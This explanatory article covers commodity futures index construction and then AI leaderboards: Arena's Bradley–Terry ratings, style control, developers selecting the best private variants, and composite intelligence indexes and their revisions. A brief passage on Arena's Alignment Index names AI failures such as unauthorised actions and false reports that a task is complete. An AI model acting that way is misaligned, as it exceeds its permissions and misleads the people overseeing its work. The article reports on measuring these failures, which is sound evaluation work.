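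The original example gave rebalancing an advantage by assuming that every gain would reverse. In *Portfolio Rebalancing*, Huss and Maloney (2017), who work for the investment firm AQR, make this point about Erb and Harvey's phrase, noting that if all the assets end at their starting prices, prices have already reverted. They agree that rebalancing usually doesn't raise expected wealth, but they think the spread of possible outcomes matters as well as the average. They simulated three unrelated assets over ten years, starting with $1. The mean result was $2.71 with or without rebalancing. Rebalancing raised the median from $2.51 to $2.54 and the 10th percentile from $1.55 to $1.59, and lowered the 90th percentile from $4.11 to $4.05.

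Cuthbertson, Hayley and colleagues (2015), in *Diversification Returns, Rebalancing Returns and Volatility Pumping*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing growth rates. When returns have no pattern over time, portfolios with and without rebalancing initially grow at the same expected rate. The rates diverge only as drifting weights make one portfolio more volatile than the other. Contrary to Willenbrock, they find no extra gain from buying low and selling high.

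Despite this criticism, an investor who followed Gorton and Rouwenhorst's rule would have earned the 4.5%, before trading costs. The −0.51% is a weighted average of compound returns, which, as Huss and Maloney point out, is generally not the return on any portfolio that people can hold. It is therefore a mistake to treat it as what commodities "really" paid and the rest as a bonus for rebalancing.

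### The CRB's geometric average

For decades, until June 2005, the CRB index weighted its commodities (17 by 2004) equally and combined their prices with a geometric mean.

When asset A doubles and asset B halves, their geometric average doesn't change, since √(2 × ½) = 1. But an investor who started with equal amounts in each gains 25%. A portfolio's gain is always the ordinary weighted average of the gains on its parts. With equal weights, this exceeds the geometric average unless all the parts change by the same percentage. Chambers and Zdanowicz cite a 1985 proof by Brennan and Schwartz that even continuous rebalancing can't reproduce the average compound return of risky assets.

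Erb and Harvey's formula puts the shortfall at about 2.7 percentage points a year if the CRB's 17 commodities had a volatility of 25% and an average correlation of 0.09, like the 12 commodities they studied. The CRB returned 4.2 points a year less than the Dow Jones-AIG index in 1991–2004, so the type of average could account for more than half of the gap. This is a rough estimate because the two sets of commodities and periods differ.

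In June 2005 the publishers of the CRB index stopped using a geometric average and equal weights. They also removed platinum, added petrol, aluminium and nickel, and changed the name slightly, to the Reuters/Jefferies CRB Index. A chart of "the CRB" that spans this change therefore joins two differently constructed indexes.

### Returns from before an index existed

When publishers launch an index, they usually also calculate its values for earlier years. This backfilled history uses real prices, but nobody was following the index in those years, and its designers already knew which commodities had done well.

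The GSCI's history begins in December 1969, more than 20 years before futures on the index started trading in 1992. Erb and Harvey give its total return from 1969 to May 2004 as 12.2% a year, against 11.2% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. That looks like strong support for the claim that commodities pay as well as shares. But the result depends on the backfilled years:

| Period | GSCI | S&P 500 |
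|---|---|---|
| 1969–1991, backfilled | 15.3% | 11.6% |
| 1991–May 2004, mostly live | 7.0% | 10.4% |

The index's membership also changed. At first it contained only cattle, corn, soybeans and wheat, and in the early 1970s cattle made up more than half of it. By 2004 cattle made up less than 5%, and crude oil was the largest component. The 12.2% is therefore for an investment that gradually shifted from mainly farm products to mainly energy.

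Besides hindsight, the fall in returns could also reflect the earlier period's higher interest rates, which raised the return on collateral, and the commodity boom of the 1970s. Gorton and Rouwenhorst's equally weighted portfolio, which followed a much simpler rule, also did very well, returning 19% a year in 1965–1974. The early GSCI figures fairly record how those commodities performed, but they are weak evidence of what an investor would have chosen to hold in 1970 or should expect from the index today.

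Backfilling also affects the comparison of the three indexes. The Dow Jones-AIG index began trading in July 1998, so more than half of its record for 1991–2004 is hypothetical. In those backfilled years it returned 4.1% a year and the GSCI 0.5%. Together with the returns for the whole period, these figures imply that after July 1998 it returned about 13% a year and the GSCI about 15%, so the Dow Jones-AIG index's entire lead came from years before anyone could invest in it. Its designers could see in 1998 that an index weighted heavily toward energy had just done badly. But the GSCI's later lead may be due as much to the recovery of oil prices as to any bias in the newer index's design.

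### Failed contracts and the comparison with shares

Historical data can also have survivorship bias. For example, the average return of companies that still exist overstates what shareholders earned, because it omits companies that went bankrupt. Gorton and Rouwenhorst acknowledged that their database mostly covered futures contracts that had survived or traded for a long time. They weren't sure which way this would bias the result, because exchanges drop a contract when too few people trade it, which doesn't necessarily mean that its buyers lost money.

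Later research suggests that leaving out failed contracts does inflate measured returns. Janardanan, Qiao and Rouwenhorst (2026), in *An Index of Commodity Futures Returns Since 1871*, report that contracts with poor returns for investors were more likely to disappear. They collected prices from newspapers and exchange yearbooks for 230 American contracts, including those that failed, and built an equally weighted index, rebalanced monthly.

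Their index earned an average premium over Treasury bills of 5.4% a year according to the paper's summary and 5.5% according to its table. The compound figure is 4.5%. The following table gives simple averages from this study and from Bhardwaj and colleagues:

| Period | Source | Commodity futures premium | Share premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2004 | Bhardwaj and colleagues | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 2005–2014 | Bhardwaj and colleagues | 3.7% | 7.1% |
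| 1871–1922 | Janardanan and colleagues | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| 1923–1974 | Janardanan and colleagues | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 1975–2025 | Janardanan and colleagues | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| 1871–2025 | Janardanan and colleagues | 5.5% | 6.6% |

A broad set of commodity futures has returned more than Treasury bills in each of the three long periods, and counting the failed contracts doesn't remove that premium. Over the full 155 years, the premium divided by volatility was 0.38 for futures and 0.41 for shares, so their returns for the risk taken were similar.

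The claim that commodities return as much as shares is much less secure. Since 1975 the premium on shares has been about twice as large as that on commodities. The decade after Gorton and Rouwenhorst's original sample is too short to settle the matter because returns are so volatile, and the 3.7% commodity premium for 2005–2014 wasn't significantly different from zero. *Commodities for the Long Run* (Levine, Ooi and Richardson, 2016) also found positive average returns in data from 1877 to 2015, but concluded that the evidence did not support returns as high as those of shares. Its data covered only seven commodities before 1945, so its early results are less representative than those of Janardanan and colleagues.

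Investors can infer little about a particular index even from a positive premium for the equally weighted portfolio. From 2005 to 2014, that portfolio had a compound total return of 4.0% a year. Over nearly the same period, the GSCI, which has a much larger share of energy, lost 4.6% a year, according to LeCompte.

In their index going back to 1871, Janardanan and colleagues treat the same commodity on two exchanges as two commodities, so wheat is counted once for Chicago and again for Buffalo. Because each entry gets equal weight, wheat can have more weight than a commodity with a single market. The index is also entirely backfilled, and its formula doesn't deduct trading costs, which would be significant with monthly rebalancing across dozens of contracts. Its protection against hindsight comes from using a simple rule and including contracts that failed.

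The industry has funded much of this research. AIG Financial Products helped fund the original study by Gorton and Rouwenhorst, and one of the three big indexes carried AIG's name. Janardanan still works for SummerHaven, and two of the three people who wrote *Commodities for the Long Run* worked for AQR, which also sells commodity investments. That paper shows that such ties don't always lead to the most flattering conclusion.

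### What publishers have to disclose

Index publishers' rulebooks let outsiders check many of these choices. Under the GSCI's rules, as Erb and Harvey summarise them, each commodity's weight is its average production over five years divided by the total for all members. The Dow Jones-AIG index reset its weights every year using both production and trading data. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which now publishes the GSCI, gives each index a launch date and labels earlier values as back-tested.

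In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators, set out broader standards in its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks*. The principles followed the scandal over banks' manipulation of Libor, an interest rate benchmark. Under them, a benchmark's administrator should publish the method in enough detail for users to understand how the number is produced and judge whether it represents what they want to measure. The administrator should also disclose the benchmark's limitations, explain the role of expert judgement, review the method periodically, and give notice of important changes, with reasons.

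The principles are not laws in themselves, and they don't prescribe weights, so an index with 72% in energy can comply as fully as one with 18%. But a published launch date and weights are enough to show that the Dow Jones-AIG index's lead came from the hypothetical years before its launch, or that a bet on "commodities" was mostly a bet on oil.

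## What Arena ratings measure when people vote between chatbots

Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The research group LMSYS launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports 4,700 valid votes in about the first week, and by June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million. Journalists and AI companies often quote Arena's ratings to show which model is best.

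Arena discloses much of its method, as publishers of commodity indexes do, and LMArena released the code that calculates the ratings. But readers can't check a model's rating against anything like an investor's return, so what the rating means depends on where the votes come from and what Arena does with them.

### From a vote to a rating

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner or declaring a tie. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a well-known name shouldn't influence the choice.

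A plain win percentage would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports teams and video game players. It assumes that each model has a single rating R, and that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

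A program then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Only the gaps between ratings affect that likelihood, so Arena has to fix one model's rating to set the level of the others. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114.

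Suppose chatbot A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. Each result corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. A and C have not been compared directly, but the fitted ratings put A about 141 points above C, which predicts that A would win 69% of their battles. The prediction could be wrong if, for example, C is unusually good at the kind of prompt that A handles badly.

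| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 11 points | 51.6% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

A model with a 100-point lead therefore loses more than a third of its battles against the lower-rated model, if ties count as half a loss. With an 11-point lead, it wins only one or two more battles per hundred than it would against an equally rated model.

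### Voters, prompts and opponents

An Arena rating measures visitors' preference for a model's answers to their own prompts over the answers of the other models Arena showed them. The visitors, prompts and opposing models can all change while the rated model stays the same.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, which would help a model that is good at Russian or Chinese. It also cites a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mention Chaucer. At the time, Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so the ratings couldn't measure how well models handle very long documents.

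Voters also rarely check facts. In July 2026 Arena used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims models had made in battles. It found only a weak positive correlation between how factual a model is and how much people like its answers. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%. As that weight increases, OpenAI's and xAI's models tend to rise or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tend to fall or hold steady. These results depend on the accuracy of the search agents, which Arena calibrated against a set of verified examples.

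Uninformative refusals also do badly with voters. Making a model more cautious could therefore lower its rating, even if the caution prevents harm.

### Style control

Visitors tend to prefer longer answers, and headings, bold text and lists can also help. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds these features to the Bradley–Terry fit. In logarithms, the odds that A beats B become

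(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

where β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. The program estimates the strengths and the style effects together. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length. Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) differ by only 2% on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%.

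Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B but usually writes longer answers. Suppose also that each model wins half the time when their answers are equally long. Ordinary ratings would put A 70 points ahead, while ratings with style control would put the two roughly level.

When Li and colleagues applied style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

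Style control can also remove too much. An answer that works through the reasoning is longer, but it may also be better, and the fit can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomised trials as a next step. The effects of style also vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company went back to the ordinary fit as the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

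### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta announced its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard. Meta released a different model for download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

A few days before that ranking, Arena had published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with a lot of emojis. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied training its models on test sets and blamed early technical problems for reports of uneven quality.

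The 1417 may have been an accurate rating of the experimental version, but readers took it as a rating of the product. More votes would not have corrected that mistake. Style control lowered the experimental version only to fifth place, so the features it covered at the time seem to explain little of the difference between the two versions. The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the gap look larger than it was, because many models had almost the same score. The released model also did better on a broader set of tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models that Epoch's index covered at its release.

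### Publishing the best of several scores

Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They identified the variants by asking each one who had made it, so some could belong to another company. A developer could compare all of its private scores and release only the highest-scoring variant.

This inflates ratings even if the variants are identical. A limited number of votes leaves some random error in every score, and the highest of several scores has probably had good luck. If *s* is the standard error of one score, the best of N scores will on average exceed the true rating by about 0.56*s* for two variants, 1.54*s* for 10, 2.00*s* for 27 and 2.25*s* for 50. With evenly matched opponents and no ties, *s* is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000, which gives the following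 averages:

| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 4 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, and the difference is probably chance, but a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits from it.

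Real variants also differ in quality, so the highest score partly reflects a better model. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The top score will be about 42 points above the family's average. About 38 of those points come from finding a variant that voters prefer, and about 4 come from luck.

The two sides disagreed mainly about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, but about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary of findings. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of the variants arbitrarily and that this spread determines the gain. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table, especially since ties would lower the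 14.

In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena also objects that the researchers didn't use the Bradley–Terry model. The paper's current text describes simulated battles with a Bradley–Terry fit, so that objection no longer seems to apply, but the objection about the spread still seems to.

LMArena is therefore right that luck adds little to a model's rating once the model has thousands of votes. The effect shrinks further as people vote on the released model. If LMArena keeps the old votes, adding an equal number of new ones roughly halves the error. But where ratings are close together, 11 points can still move a model several places.

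LMArena also argues that the rest of the gain is legitimate, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the reader wants to know which released model Arena's visitors like most, but less convincing as a guide to which company builds better models in general, since one company may have used Arena's votes to choose from 27 candidates while another submitted a single model. As with Maverick, the variant that visitors like best may not be the best for other uses.

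### The rest of the dispute

Singh and colleagues studied 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Several disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. LMArena also had a commercial interest in defending its leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while models from the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. A provider's share of battles is a poor indicator of how much people use its models. More battles make a rating more precise but don't raise it on average. They also let the provider see more of the prompts.

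The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of the total. LMArena put it at 40.9% and said the researchers had reported only 8.8%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers release the weights but not everything else. Together these make 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about whether the second group counts as open.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena are each partly right about private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy, but LMArena says it published its rules in March 2024, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* does allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. LMArena also promised that a later version would state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. That doesn't prove LMArena refused any provider, and LMArena says it helped Cohere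 test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI tested.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena battles. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively. The 112% improvement they report is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

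LMArena objects that this experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, with a language model as the judge instead of human votes. The objection is sound with respect to the number, because nobody has shown that Arena data more than doubles a model's win rate on the live site. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that may not hold for a model trained to do well on such prompts. In their NeurIPS slides, Singh and colleagues present the result as a gain in ArenaHard scores and a risk for Arena, which is fair. The risk is plausible because about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word the following month.

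Singh and colleagues also counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing to voters, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly. The count is sound, but the effect of these removals on the ratings is less certain. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of tasks was changing altered the order of the others. But the simulated models' relative performance varied sharply by task. One beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so the effect on the real leaderboard could be much smaller.

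### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove from Arena's data to change the top model. Their method estimates which votes do most to keep the leader ahead, removes them and recalculates the ratings. In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed the top model.

When a model has 3,000 votes, removing a typical vote changes its rating by only about a tenth of a point. Removing two votes can therefore reverse the order of the leaders only if the gap between their ratings is far smaller than the margin of error. First place on the leaderboard was effectively a tie, and a headline naming one winner would have reported a difference that the votes couldn't support.

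The method looked for the two votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Losing two votes at random would be very unlikely to have the same effect, and two votes couldn't move a model that trails by 100 points into first place. The result doesn't show that the whole ranking is arbitrary, or that anyone tampered with it. Rankings from MT-bench, a separate dataset, were harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-bench uses expert judges and carefully written prompts. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference to how easily rankings could be overturned.

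### Different voters with the same ratings

If model A beats model B in 60% of battles, everyone might prefer A on 60% of prompts, or 60% of people might always prefer A while the other 40% always prefer B. The rating gap is 70 points in both cases, but in the second case the lower-rated model is the right choice for 40% of people.

In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues construct a larger example with six models, *a* to *f*. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the second, ten groups of equal size each rank them in a different order. For every pair of models, 60% of people in both populations prefer the alphabetically earlier one, so the votes produce the same ratings, with *a*, *b* and *c* highest. Everyone in the second population has one of those three as their favourite, while 40% of people in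 the first like those three least.

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a standard from election theory. A list of *k* models passes if no more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% prefer *f* to all of the top three, which exceeds the limit of 33%.

They found that Bradley–Terry rankings could fail this test in experiments derived from Arena data, and they propose a ranking method that does better. The method needs more comparisons from each person as the list of chatbots gets longer, and it assumes that people vote consistently. Because the voters were partly simulated, the experiments don't show how many of Arena's real visitors the current ranking serves badly.

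Separate leaderboards can help, and in November 2025 Arena introduced rankings for eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and another for the 5.5% of prompts it considers expert-level. But people in the same field may still want different answers to the same question.

### Arena's rules and newer scores

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the current rules, several of which address the problems of 2025:

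- Arena lists only models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks. A developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the planned release, and Arena removes it if it turns out to be different.
- A model needs at least 1,000 votes. If Arena collected them before the release, it marks the rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
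- Retired models appear on a public list, and the fit gives less weight to battles between models that appear often.
- Any developer may test several unreleased variants, subject to capacity. Arena shares the results privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant.

The last rule means that developers can still pick the best of many variants. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently, but the current rules don't require this, so readers can't tell how many variants a developer tested to get a rating. The rules also don't specify how many new votes are enough. In 2025 LMArena proposed 2,000 for models from developers who had tested more than ten at once.

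Arena also keeps changing which votes it counts. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. These battles involve longer and harder prompts. Voters in them favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added corrections for both biases but warned that scores could still shift slightly.

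Since July 2026, Arena has also given some new models a score, called AutoEval, before anyone has voted on them. The score comes from a model trained on past votes to predict which answer people would prefer. In Arena's tests, the predicted rankings correlated with those from human votes at more than 0.98. Arena says that even human votes can't separate models within five points of each other.

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, rates models on longer tasks, partly by how the model and the user behave. One of its scores originally measured how quickly a model recovered from a failed computer command, so a model that never made a mistake got no credit. On 12 October Arena replaced that measure with the number of failures per command, and many models changed position.

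A few days earlier Arena had launched an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. The index comes much closer to measuring safety than the votes do, but it depends on how reliably Arena can detect such failures. Even for the simpler command score, the old rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors.

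## Composite intelligence indexes and how a revision moves the ranking

Arena bases its ratings on people's votes alone. Artificial Analysis instead runs each model through a set of tests and publishes a weighted average of the results as its Intelligence Index.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026. This version has nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the total.

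| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that span several weeks and thousands of files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software that its maintainers would accept | 15% |
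| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not making up answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard academic questions | 10% |

Models with the same overall score can have very different category scores. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The average is 26, its official score, but its highest category score is about three times its lowest.

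### From an Elo rating to a share of the total

Most of the tests produce a percentage, which Artificial Analysis multiplies by the weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead, mostly from comparisons between models' work, much as Arena derives ratings from votes. Artificial Analysis converts it with the rule

clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

where "clamp" means that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led this test in October with a rating of 1812. The rule gives it 1312/2000, or 0.656, which is worth 9.8 of the 15 points available.

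Another 100 Elo points would add 100/2000 = 0.05 to the scaled score, which at a 15% weight raises the index by 0.75 points. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, so even a clear lead on one of the most heavily weighted tests adds less than a point. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points, though the published weight would still be 15%. How strongly a test affects the ranking therefore depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight.

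When Artificial Analysis adds a model to the index, it freezes the AA-Briefcase rating used in the model's total so that later additions don't change old totals. The rating on the test's own page can still change, so the published parts of a score may no longer add up exactly to the total.

Language models do at least part of the grading on tests that carry about three-fifths of the index's weight. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce any bias a judge has towards models from its own family. One judge from the panel decides each check.

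Changing the grader can change a model's score. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests and updated a fourth. Most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Its answers on the three regraded tests hadn't changed, so better grading could explain the gain, though the updated fourth test may also have contributed.

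### Three versions in a week

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 61. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the original announcement, which put Astra level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Many people found this hard to believe. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had called Astra a generational leap, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) reports that critics blamed the index. The dispute also mattered in South Korea, where the government had used the index to help choose which domestic AI developers to support. The entrant that scored highest on the index had been eliminated in the overall assessment, amid complaints that developers were training for benchmarks.

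On 4 September, the day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 of the index with version 4.2. Version 4.3 followed within days. The weights below for 4.1.1 are the ones Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June for version 4.1, which had the same tests.

| Test | 4.1.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA, office documents | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | – | 15% | 15% |
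| τ³-Banking, customer service | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% | 10% | 10%, harder edition |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| CritPt | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 6% | – | – |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | 10% | 10% |

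Version 4.2 moved 34% of the total weight from some tests to others. Version 4.3 changed less, replacing τ³-Banking and switching to a new edition of Terminal-Bench. These are the resulting gaps, in index points:

| Version | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra compared with Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Level | 5 behind |
| 4.2 | 4 ahead | Behind |
| 4.3 | 6 ahead | Level |

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to account for nearly all of the 6-point lead over Sol. Multiplying each difference by the test's weight gives these contributions:

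- Astra made up an answer 51% of the time when it didn't give a correct one, against 92% for Sol, which is worth about 2.1 points.
- Its score on the new Terminal-Bench was 19.2 percentage points higher, worth 1.9.
- Its AA-Briefcase rating was about 90 points higher, worth 0.7.
- Its results on AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and factual accuracy were each worth about 0.4.

These add up to 5.9 points, so the remaining tests must have roughly cancelled out.

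The largest item came from AA-Omniscience, which was already in version 4.1.1 with slightly lower weights. The same improvements would have given Astra about 2 points in that version, so it must have lost about as much on other tests to finish level with Sol. One loss was on GDPval-AA, where Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. Version 4.2 halved that test's weight.

### Whether the revision was fair

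Artificial Analysis gave several reasons for version 4.2. The best models all scored too high on GPQA Diamond for the test to separate them. The new tests were harder and more realistic, and more of them had private questions. Artificial Analysis had been preparing version 5 for months and brought parts of it forward because AI was advancing so quickly. It had also "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during major launches.

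Critics objected to the timing. Artificial Analysis changed the index the day after publishing a result many people thought was wrong, and the new versions produced a result closer to what those people expected.

There is good evidence that the changes were part of an existing plan. Every test that Artificial Analysis added in September was still in version 5 in late October, although it had cut GDP.pdf's weight from 10% to 5%. It also dropped GDPval-AA. The revised ranking agrees better with Epoch AI's separate index, which puts Astra above Sol by 4 points.

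The objection still applies even if every change was an improvement. If a publisher revises its index after surprising results but not after expected ones, the index will gradually come to agree with prevailing opinion, and readers can no longer use it as independent evidence of whether that opinion is right. A publisher could avoid this by setting revision dates in advance and publishing scores under both the old and new versions for a few months.

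Version 4.3 was probably a better guide to the models than 4.1.1. But the publisher could defend either version on its merits, and Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 5 points in one and tied with it in the other. That makes a difference of a few index points much less informative.

### Comparing scores from different versions

The September revision also lowered scores in general. Astra fell from 61 to 53, Sol from 61 to 47 and Fable 5.1 from 66 to 53, because the new tests were harder.

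There had been a larger drop in January 2026, when version 4.0 replaced version 3. Artificial Analysis removed three tests that developers often cited in their marketing and added harder ones. According to VentureBeat, the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below. On a chart of the highest published score over time, AI would appear to get much worse that month, recover to a score of 66 by early September, and get worse again within a week.

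Economists link the old and new versions of a price index at a date when both exist, but that works poorly here because the ratio of new to old scores differs by model. In September, Astra's new score was 87% of its old one, Fable 5.1's about 80% and Sol's 77%, so a conversion based on any one model would misplace the others.

In June, Artificial Analysis described the Intelligence Index as "tracking AI progress". In October it launched a separate Progress Index, which measures capability over time on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis can therefore keep changing the tests in the main index, but readers have to know not to compare its scores across versions. Raschka, who lists the scores in a gallery of open models, stores each version separately and warns that a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as the models. On 2 November, only 15 of the 87 gallery models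 with a page on the site had a total for version 5.0, so readers often couldn't compare old and new models under the same rules.

The cost figures have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put the model's average cost per index task at $1.67 under version 4.1.1, $3.26 under version 4.3 and $6.24 under version 5. The tasks had changed, and the same model now cost nearly four times as much to run on an average one.

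### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by estimating how hard each test is. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula closely resembles the one behind Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opposing chatbot. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

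Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models of similar capability well, but only near its own difficulty.

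A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and models don't all have to take the same tests. Adding a harder benchmark doesn't automatically lower everyone's score, because the program assigns it a higher difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a first version based on nearly 40 benchmarks and lists longer-term trends among the index's purposes.

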